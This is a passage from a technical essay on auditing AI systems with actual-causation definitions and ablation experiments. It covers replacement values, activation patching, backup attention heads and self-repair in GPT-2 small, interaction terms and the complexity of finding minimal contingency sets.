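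Philosophers disagree about whether this relativity is a defect. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, thinks it is, and builds a theory whose verdicts don't change when inessential variables are removed. But the modeller must label each value as a default or a departure from it, and someone must then defend the labels. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities its author has in mind. In one example, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things lives beside a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. "If the chip were red, the pigeon would peck" is true if the factory's range stays fixed, and false if the chip could have been any shade of red.

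*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends letting causal claims depend on the choice of variables, starting from the idea that causal concepts exist to help people work out how to change things. That fits auditing well, since an auditor usually wants to know what a particular set of switches could have done. But it also means that the result depends heavily on the choices of whoever draws up the list. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) asks for a clear rationale for every causal model and, ideally, peer review, while admitting that this raises the question of who may build the models. Caltais and colleagues defend giving an intermediate step its own variable on the ground that it might fail even when everything feeding into it works, and an auditor can use that as a test.

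### Components that determine one another

A model's inputs are often linked, and ignoring the links changes the list of causes. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) combine a neural network with a structural causal model of its inputs. In their introductory example, a bank's network scores a loan applicant on five yes-or-no features. Negative cashflow without a guarantor tends to produce unsecured exposure, so changing the cashflow may also change the exposure.

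Their case study uses the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a small sample of cases each year to measure payment errors. Strobel and colleagues trained a network on the programme's 2024 records to predict which households' cases contain an error. Each household has 20 yes-or-no features, of which ten are basic facts and ten follow from those facts under federal rules. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two simpler features. The network flagged 11 distinct profiles in the test data for review. A branch-and-bound search then found every minimal actual cause of each flag under the modified definition.

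The researchers then deleted the links between features and searched again. The median number of causes per profile rose from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes in this second list, only 166 (14.8%) matched a cause found with the links in place. Strobel and colleagues also recomputed the ten derived features after making each change on the list. In 167 cases (14.9%), the network still flagged the household, and they call these causes spurious. In artificial test cases, ignoring the links similarly produced 59% more causes, but the search found only 33% of the true minimal ones.

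A cause that Strobel and colleagues would call spurious can still be a cause under the modified definition, because that definition allows a witness and their recomputing check does not. In the loan example, negative cashflow is a cause only while unsecured exposure stays as it was, so it would fail the check they applied to the SNAP results. Changing a spurious cause changes the outcome only for a household whose features contradict the rules. Such a cause is useless for advising households, but it may still show what the network responds to.

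The percentages are also specific to this model of the rules, which omits deductions and state waivers, and to this network, which is a weak predictor. It was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer.

### What "off" means

In the invoice pipeline, "off" has so far meant that the reader returns nothing. It could mean other things. With the rule check already off, the comparator holds the invoice if the reader's figure differs from the 120 on the delivery note, which gives these results:

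| What replaces the reading of 1,200 | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Paid | What if the company retired the reader? |
| Zero | Stopped | What if the reader returned a zero? |
| The average quantity, say 310 | Stopped | What if the reader gave a typical figure whatever the page said? |
| The reading from a random invoice, say 75 | Stopped | What if the reading were plausible but unrelated to this page? |
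| The reading from a corrected copy of this invoice, 120 | Paid | What difference did the inflated quantity make? |
| A misreading that drops the last zero, 120 | Paid | What if the reader made a mistake it is known to make? |

The reader counts as a cause in three rows and not in three others. One value that changes the outcome is enough to make the reader a cause, so an auditor who tries only zero would wrongly rule it out. Injecting a realistic error comes closest to answering what a company wants to know after an incident, but the error has to be one that the component really makes. A misreading of 7,200 would still have led the comparator to hold the invoice.

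Switching off a component of a neural network means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer always receives some number. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways the replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, and this can lead the model to treat the input as a different one or push it into a state that never occurred in training. Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant that harms performance least, to minimize spoofing.

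They compared methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of what these usual methods measure on this task is therefore spoofing. Swapping in the value from a matched sentence with other names came much closer, with optimal ablation doing 88.9% as much damage as the swap. But a matched swap leaves in place everything the two sentences share, and some tasks have no good match. Zero is the hardest to justify because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

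Whether a finding holds can depend on the values that replace a component's output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined circuits, small groups of components that carry out a task. With resampled values, circuits in every model did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them. With mean values, this advantage was not significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), single ablation scored between 0.603 and 0.753 at identifying backup heads, depending on the replacement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that takes account of other ablated heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across replacements.

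Sometimes the choice of off state makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and replacements tailored to each sum all made it return to ordinary addition every time. Such agreement is good evidence, and trying a second replacement usually takes little extra work. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) builds the comparison into its method, testing the same heads by removal and by patching in two directions.

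Showing that a component is irrelevant takes more than one replacement value. Under the strict standard in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an irrelevant component should tolerate being set to any value it took during pretraining. The researchers found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation and settled for mean ablation. "Off" can also mean leaving something out of training, which *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) separates from disturbing a model already trained. If a model's predictions of people's choices barely change when the experimenter alters the record of their rewards, that doesn't show that the people ignored rewards, because the model may have been relying on their earlier choices.

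### Checking that the switch works

A well-chosen off state helps only if the code implements it correctly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in existing code meant to zero one attention head at a time. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 heads, whose outputs sit side by side in one long vector until a matrix called the output projection mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed a little of many heads' output instead of isolating one head. To isolate a head, the code should zero its slice just before the projection.

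To see how much this mattered, Huang gave the model four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, then measured the probability it gave to the fourth word. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and corrected code were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Measuring accuracy could also have hidden the effects. The model got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of additions. Ablation can't push accuracy below zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, ablating a head can greatly lower the probability of the right answer without changing the model's top answer. Huang therefore used the logarithm of that probability, which can change in both cases.

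Some heads will top any ranking, so the experiment also needed controls. Huang picked the top five heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

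It is much less clear whether these heads matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but random sets produced at least as large a difference about 8% of the time. In a larger run the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it 27% of the time. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was clear (0.492), and the two versions of the code again disagreed completely. All of these tests used zero ablation, so spoofing may account for part of the effects.

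In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that an ablation supports a claim about the kind of ablation, the measure and the prompts used. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are looking for and the interventions that would reveal it.

### Turning a score into yes or no

Many models produce a score, which a threshold has to turn into a yes-or-no outcome. The position of the threshold can matter as much as anything in the pipeline. Suppose a different invoice checker adds up three warning signals, worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and stops the invoice if the total reaches a threshold. All three are present, so the total is 0.9, and switching off a signal subtracts its value. The degrees of responsibility are:

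| Threshold | Signal worth 0.4 | Signal worth 0.3 | Signal worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.35 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a threshold of 0.80, every signal is necessary. At 0.35, the checker follows the same equation as the original pipeline, since the largest signal is enough alone and the other two are enough together. At 0.25, the weakest signal is irrelevant because either of the others is enough without it. At 0.15, the weakest signal is a cause again because it could stop the invoice alone. Above 0.90, the checker would not have stopped the invoice, so there would be no stop to explain.

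The loan example behaves the same way. The applicant's risk score is 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. Without high expenses the score would be 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the classification. If the threshold were 0.4, they would not be a cause, because 0.41 would still count as high risk. In their artificial tests, Strobel and colleagues define the outcome as a score within 0.3 of the original. Under that definition, high expenses would not be a cause either, because removing them lowers the score by only 0.25.

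If the system had its own threshold, the auditor should use the one in force at the time. Otherwise, the auditor has to choose a threshold and should repeat the analysis at nearby values.

### What to write down before testing

1. The components, why the pipeline divides there, and any server, model or data source that several of them share.
2. The values each component can take, and the combinations that cannot occur.
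3. Which version of the definition applies, which components will recompute after a change, and which the test will hold at their actual values.
4. The replacement value, the question it answers, and a second replacement to try as a check.
5. A test that the switch alters the intended component and nothing else at that point, and that undoing it restores the original output.
6. The outcome in one sentence, with its threshold and the nearby thresholds to try.
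7. For any ranking of components, the examples reserved for measurement and the matched components for comparison.
8. The inputs, software versions and random seeds needed to rerun the case.

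## How much single ablation misses inside language models

Single ablations are harder to run in a language model than in an invoice pipeline, because nobody designed the model's parts to do separate jobs. But a language model has the advantage that an experimenter can switch off any combination of parts and rerun it as often as needed. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for one task in GPT-2 small, so that task is the best place to measure what single ablation misses.

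The task is to predict the next word in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the usual measure of success is the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

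They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replacement value travels only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from a head to the output. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. The circuit works in three steps:

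1. Duplicate-token heads, along with previous-token and induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads read the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Heads L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 do most of the copying (L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9). Two others, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being overconfident.

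### Backup heads and self-repair, 2022–2023

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the name. They labelled the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like the primary heads, two copy both names equally, and two mostly follow the subject's name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

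McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model factual prompts and measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets everything after it recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of something they might use. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more.

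McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. It can happen without a backup taking over for the ablated part. Some of the later MLP layers (the blocks that alternate with attention) normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Those are early results on old models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related kind of cancellation in runs with nothing ablated. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tends to undo part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed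 with it. The pattern is learned during training. In one OLMo model, it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible at 21%.

GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the name-mover results. But it matters when ablating a whole layer of a newer model. Removing the layer also removes what the next layer would have corrected, so the measured loss will probably understate what the layer wrote. A small ablation effect may mean that the component does nothing, that another component compensated for its removal, or that another component stopped counteracting it.

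### The size of the gap

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the damage from ablating the name movers and their backups, separately and together. The intact model's margin on the paper's prompts was 2.57.

| Heads switched off | Sum of the single effects | Fall in margin when switched off together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

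Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum, so the excess depends on how these particular heads relate to one another.

When the three primary heads are removed, heads that nobody had labelled as backups compensate for about as much of the loss as the eight documented backups do. In the intact model, the primary heads directly contribute 2.52 to the margin. Removing them raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the contribution of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16.

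With all eleven heads ablated, the model still got 71.4% of the prompts right. If the outcome is the yes-or-no statement "the model scored 'Mary' above 'John'", it still holds on most prompts after the joint ablation. An auditor looking for a contingency set for L9H9 would then probably have to change heads outside the eleven.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measuring each head more sensitively need not reveal a backup. Suppose the network multiplies a backup head's output by 0 while the primary head works and by 1 when the primary head is gone. While the primary head works, removing the backup or slightly changing its value has no effect, just as with a head connected to nothing. Any score computed from these measurements must treat the backup and the disconnected head alike, however precise it is. Real backups are rarely this dormant, but the closer they come to it, the less an experimenter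 can learn about them from the intact model.

### Interactions between sets of components

To say exactly what the single ablations leave out, let Δ(M) be the effect of switching off a set of components M: the output with everything on, minus the output with M off. If A and B acted independently, Δ(AB) would equal Δ(A) + Δ(B). Their interaction is whatever is left over:

I(AB) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

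For three components, one subtracts the single effects and the pair interactions:

I(ABC) = Δ(ABC) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) − Δ(C) − I(AB) − I(AC) − I(BC)

Each single effect also appears, with a minus sign, inside two of the pair interactions. Writing those out gives

I(ABC) = Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB) − Δ(AC) − Δ(BC) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C)

The signs alternate in the same way for a set T of any size. With |T| for the number of members and Δ = 0 for the empty set,

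I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R), summed over every subset R of T

If we count each single effect as an interaction of size one, the interactions of all non-empty subsets of M add up to exactly Δ(M), because the effect of any smaller subset R cancels. If M has k members that R lacks, the +1 and −1 coefficients on Δ(R) sum to (1 − 1)^k = 0.

For the faulty invoice, let the output be 1 if the pipeline stops it and 0 if the company pays it. Then Δ is 1 whenever an ablation lets the payment through.

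| Components switched off | Result | Δ | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | Stopped | 0 | | 0 |
| A and B | Paid | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 | 1 |
| A and C | Paid | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 | 1 |
| B and C | Stopped | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | Paid | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | −1 |

The −1 corrects a double count, because switching off A and B is enough to release the payment, and so is switching off A and C, but the company pays only once. Every set that includes the currency formatter, D, has an interaction of 0. The effect of the pipeline's checks therefore comes entirely from interactions, and ablating one component at a time shows none of it.

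An interaction is not a test for causes, although the two pairs that score 1 are also the two joint causes. The set {A, B, C} scores −1 and is not a joint cause. If a pipeline consisted only of B and C and needed both, Δ(B), Δ(C) and Δ(BC) would all be 1 and the interaction would be −1, even though single ablation would find both parts. For a pair, a positive interaction suggests that each part can replace the other, and a negative one suggests that they work in series.

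The same arithmetic applies to GPT-2 small if we treat the three primary heads as one component and the eight backups as another. Their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint damage. A full breakdown of the eleven heads would have 2,047 terms, and single ablation measures 11 of them. For all 144 heads, the number of terms has 44 digits.

### What activation patching measures

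Even one head's patching score contains an interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, start from the fact that patching can run in two directions. Take a clean prompt, a, such as the Mary and John sentence, and a corrupted one, a′, such as the version with three unrelated names. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and gives one component, M, the value it takes on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and gives M its clean value. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output for the clean prompt with M at its corrupted value, and so on. Then:

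- Noising measures the natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- Denoising measures the pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- The difference between them is the interaction of M with the rest of the model: INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

So NIE = PIE + INT, where the PIE is the part of the effect that travels through M alone and the INT is the part that depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers usually rank components by noising, and they have tended to read the result as if it were the PIE.

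Each attention head in a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. The residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. When an experimenter patches one head, this other output (the bypass) still comes from the original prompt. Later layers combine the patched output with the bypass non-linearly, so the effect of changing the head can depend on what the bypass carries.

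The bypass is always there, but the interaction can still be small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · κ

where δ_M is the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and κ is the greatest curvature of the later layers' response between the prompts. The interaction vanishes if the change of prompt leaves the head or the bypass unaffected. It also vanishes if the later layers simply add the two effects together.

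This predicts that noising and denoising will agree when the two prompts are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

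| Task | Model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
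| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The indirect-object task appears twice for GPT-2 small, with very different results, although only the corrupted prompt changed. With swapped names, the 26 heads with the highest NIE include none of the four induction heads. With unrelated names, one of those four, L5H5, ranks second. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so patching barely disturbs the heads that detect repetition. The interaction is smaller with swapped names partly because the experiment no longer tests part of the circuit, so the closest prompt is not always the best choice.

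The problem can also be hard to see in artificial test models. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from ordinary programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these models. In 99, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own separate part of the residual stream, so the components' effects mostly add. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models but fail on one trained on text.

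### Two rankings, two sets of mistakes

If the interaction distorts the NIE, one remedy is to rank heads by the PIE. This works for the name movers but fails for much of the rest of the circuit. Ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Primary name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Primary name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) |
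| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the margin by 2.575, but removing it from a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a similar result with other prompts, where restoring this head alone closed the whole gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Single ablation is more misleading for L9H6, which supplies the right answer but looks harmful because removing it raises the margin.

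Ranking by PIE underrates heads whose effect depends on other heads. In the sentence with three unrelated names, no name occurs twice, so restoring the output of one duplicate-token head has no effect because the heads it works with have no repetition to act on. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, ranks in the top 26 by PIE.

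Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in the circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of them, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. Together the two lists include 23, and the other three have strongly negative scores on both measures. Testing in both directions therefore recovers this circuit quite well, though it also picks up some heads outside it. Mueller essentially recommends this approach, counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour.

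The recommendation does not work for every structure, because both directions miss a part that has a backup and also needs a partner. The document reader in the invoice pipeline is an example. Suppose all four components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The rule check then has an NIE of 0 but a PIE of 1, because it can stop the invoice alone, so the second direction finds it. The reader has an NIE of 0 because the rule check still stops the invoice without it, and a PIE of 0 because it cannot stop the invoice without the comparator. Its INT is also 0. The formatter has the same three scores, but it has no contingency set, whereas {A} is one for the reader.

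(The signs are easy to confuse here. The rule check's INT is −1, while its pair interaction with the reader is +1, and both reflect the same redundancy. INT is the effect with the rest of the system present minus the effect with it absent. The pair interaction subtracts in the opposite order.)

INT also treats the rest of the model as a single block, so it can't show which head compensates for which. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measured interactions between particular heads and groups. With the three primary heads off, the NIE of the backup L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether the primaries are on or off. The label "backup" seems to cover both heads that compensate for the primaries and heads that contribute either way. The effect of the negative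 name mover L10H7 also changes sign, from −1.25 to +0.27, which probably explains part of the recovery outside the documented backups.

Removing all 144 heads together lowers the margin by 3.68, which is less than the 4.75 lost by removing only the circuit's 26. While the circuit is intact, removing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, those heads push the output toward the wrong name, so removing them raises the margin by 1.08. The 2005 definition guards against this by checking every part of a contingency.

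A joint ablation can also have little effect because the set is incomplete. Munigety studied features, which are directions in the model's internal values that a second network learned to pick out. Fifteen of them responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one reduced the score for its name by about 0.7, but with all fifteen ablated the model still got 98% of the prompts right. These features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's internal values at that point, so the same information could easily have been present elsewhere.

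### Are redundant causes systematically missed?

Mueller argued in 2024 that we should expect results like these almost everywhere in neural networks. Many neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some are likely to affect the same later part in similar ways. If either of two neurons alone can push a third close to its maximum, removing one leaves the third nearly unchanged. A search that removes one neuron at a time therefore gives both low scores and discards them. Such redundancy seems common, since engineers can prune networks heavily without losing much performance. Mueller concludes that one-at-a-time methods find fewer of the relevant parts than people assume, and that nobody knows how many parts they miss or what kind.

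Even a few missed components could matter, Mueller argues, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Single ablation would then miss more of some types of component than others, and a list of components could look complete while leaving out a whole type. A partly redundant component should still show a partial effect in the raw numbers, but researchers usually keep only components above some cut-off, so they may discard it. With a cut-off of 0.3, an auditor ranking by NIE would drop L9H9, the strongest name mover in the model.

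Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that a large language model contains several components that act at the same time and are each fully sufficient. More often, components' effects add, and single ablation finds each of them. Later measurements mostly fall between these two cases. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.374 from ablating the MLP in layer 1, 0.517 from ablating the one in layer 2, and 1.107 from ablating both. The interaction is 0.216, so the single ablations miss about a fifth of the joint effect. For the name movers and their backups, they miss about half. This evidence suggests that single ablation systematically understates effects rather than missing them entirely, though a cut-off can then exclude components whose effects are understated.

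The usual check on a circuit doesn't detect this understatement. Researchers normally ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether it still performs like the full model. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. One circuit alone passes the check perfectly, even though it leaves out half the mechanism. In their own results, too, a simplified circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 26-head circuit, which fell short by 0.46.

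They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares how the two then perform. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes. But they also searched for the worst case and found groups whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, against an original margin of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out other parts of the model that can contribute to the task.

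To justify including each head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues also looked for other heads to remove first, so that removing that head would then make a difference. They were searching for a contingency set, though they didn't call it that, and they measured a margin instead of a yes-or-no outcome. They found such a set for every head in the circuit, though for some heads the difference was only about 1% of the original margin.

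### Where single ablation is enough

Single ablation works well on the early part of the same circuit. The S-inhibition heads depend on the output of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 pairs across these groups have negative interactions. When parts work in series, removing any one of them breaks the chain, so single ablation detects each one. The five highest-ranked heads by NIE are all in these groups. Single ablation fails mainly at the last step, where many heads can write the same name.

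*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a broader test on six tasks and five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers used fast approximations of one-at-a-time patching scores to choose attention heads and MLP blocks, then ablated them together. On five tasks (indirect objects, addition, copying colours and two sets of science questions), this reduced accuracy clearly more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. On the sixth, Boolean logic, it made little difference. One-at-a-time scores are therefore a reasonable way to find components that matter.

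They are worse at finding components that matter for one specific task. With one scoring method, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the low-scoring components were irrelevant or merely redundant.

An auditor needs little extra computation to check whether single scores are adequate for a given set of components. If the components' joint effect is close to the sum of their single effects, and noising and denoising rank them in much the same order, the single scores probably describe them well on the prompts tested. For the eleven name-moving heads, one extra ablation would have revealed the discrepancy, but only if the auditor already knew which eleven heads to switch off.

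## Searching for the smallest contingency

An auditor usually has only a list of components that scored zero and doesn't know which of them back each other up. The surest way to find out is to switch off every combination, starting with the smallest. This is practical for something like the invoice pipeline but infeasible for a whole language model, so most of the research on this problem looks for ways to avoid testing combinations that can't matter.

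### Trying every combination

Suppose first that the components are separate switches, so that turning one off doesn't change another's setting.

1. Run the case with nothing changed and confirm that the outcome occurs.
2. Switch off each component alone. Any that ends the outcome is a but-for cause.
3. Switch off every pair, then every group of three, and so on. Skip any group that contains a smaller group already known to end the outcome.
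4. Record each group that ends the outcome as a joint cause. For each member, the rest of the group is a minimal contingency set, and the first group to include a component gives its smallest one.
5. Stop when no groups remain or the budget runs out, and write down the last size completed.

Skipping groups in step 3 doesn't miss any joint causes, because a joint cause can't contain a smaller one. For the invoice, the auditor runs four single ablations and six pairs, and finds {A, B} and {A, C}. Three of the four groups of three contain one of these pairs, so the auditor skips them, along with the group of all four. Ablating the remaining group, {B, C, D}, leaves the invoice stopped. That makes 11 ablation runs out of a possible 15.

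When components do affect one another, the modified definition also lets the auditor hold some of them at their actual values. The exhaustive search that Strobel and colleagues use as a baseline therefore has an inner loop. For each candidate group, it tries holding no other variables, then one, then two, and so on, and the first success gives a smallest witness. Each variable now has three roles (changed, held or left to recompute), so n variables have up to 3ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. For 28 variables, 3ⁿ is about 23 trillion.

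The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small are far beyond either method. At one run per second, on a single prompt, the search would take this long:

| Heads ablated together | Number of groups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 199 days |

Running many prompts or ablations at once helps, but there are 28 times as many groups of five heads as groups of four, and about nine quadrillion groups of eleven. Settling a dispute about one particular head takes fewer runs. That head has 143 possible contingency sets with one member, 10,153 with two and 477,191 with three, and testing each set takes one run with the head on and one with it off.

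### How hard the problem is in general

Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause under each version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and every known method for solving them takes exponentially long in the worst case. For problems in Σ₂ᴾ, one level up, the evidence may also be hard to check.

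| Version | Is this one component a cause? | Is this group a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values; otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Causes are always single |
| Updated, 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified, 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The D classes combine a "yes" question with a "no" question. A group is a cause if changing it can end the outcome (yes) and changing a smaller part of it can't (no). Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved those for the updated one, and Halpern those for the modified one. (Strobel and colleagues attach the D₂ᴾ result to the modified definition, but the proof concerns the updated one.)

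The differences come from what an auditor has to check. Under the original definition with two-valued variables, Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that two runs, one with the component on and one with it off, are enough to check a proposed contingency. The updated definition also requires the outcome to persist under every subset of the contingency's changes. A contingency that changes 20 components has 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty set and the full set. The modified definition needs only one run, with the candidate changed and the witness held fixed.

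Aleksandrowicz and colleagues also show how to find a degree of responsibility from yes-or-no answers. They ask whether the degree is at least some value, halve the remaining range according to the answer, and repeat. With 144 components, eight questions are enough, though each is as hard as deciding causation.

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, and a small pipeline can still be searched. Ten switches have only 1,024 settings, and the film recommender's nine retrieval routes have 512. The results do affect how easily others can check an auditor's finding. Anyone can confirm a contingency set by rerunning the pipeline, and two runs are enough if switching parts off never helps the outcome. But there is no comparably short way to check that no smaller set exists, so a reader has to trust the search or repeat it.

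### Handing the search to a solver

An auditor who has the pipeline's equations can use a general-purpose solver instead of running every combination. The solver can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, and the main work is translating the question into a form it accepts.

In integer programming, the question becomes a quantity to minimise, subject to linear constraints on whole numbers. For the invoice, let a, b, c and d be 1 if a component is on and 0 if it is off. The company pays if a = 0 and b + c ≤ 1. The solver then looks for the fewest switches to turn off:

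minimise (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c) + (1 − d)

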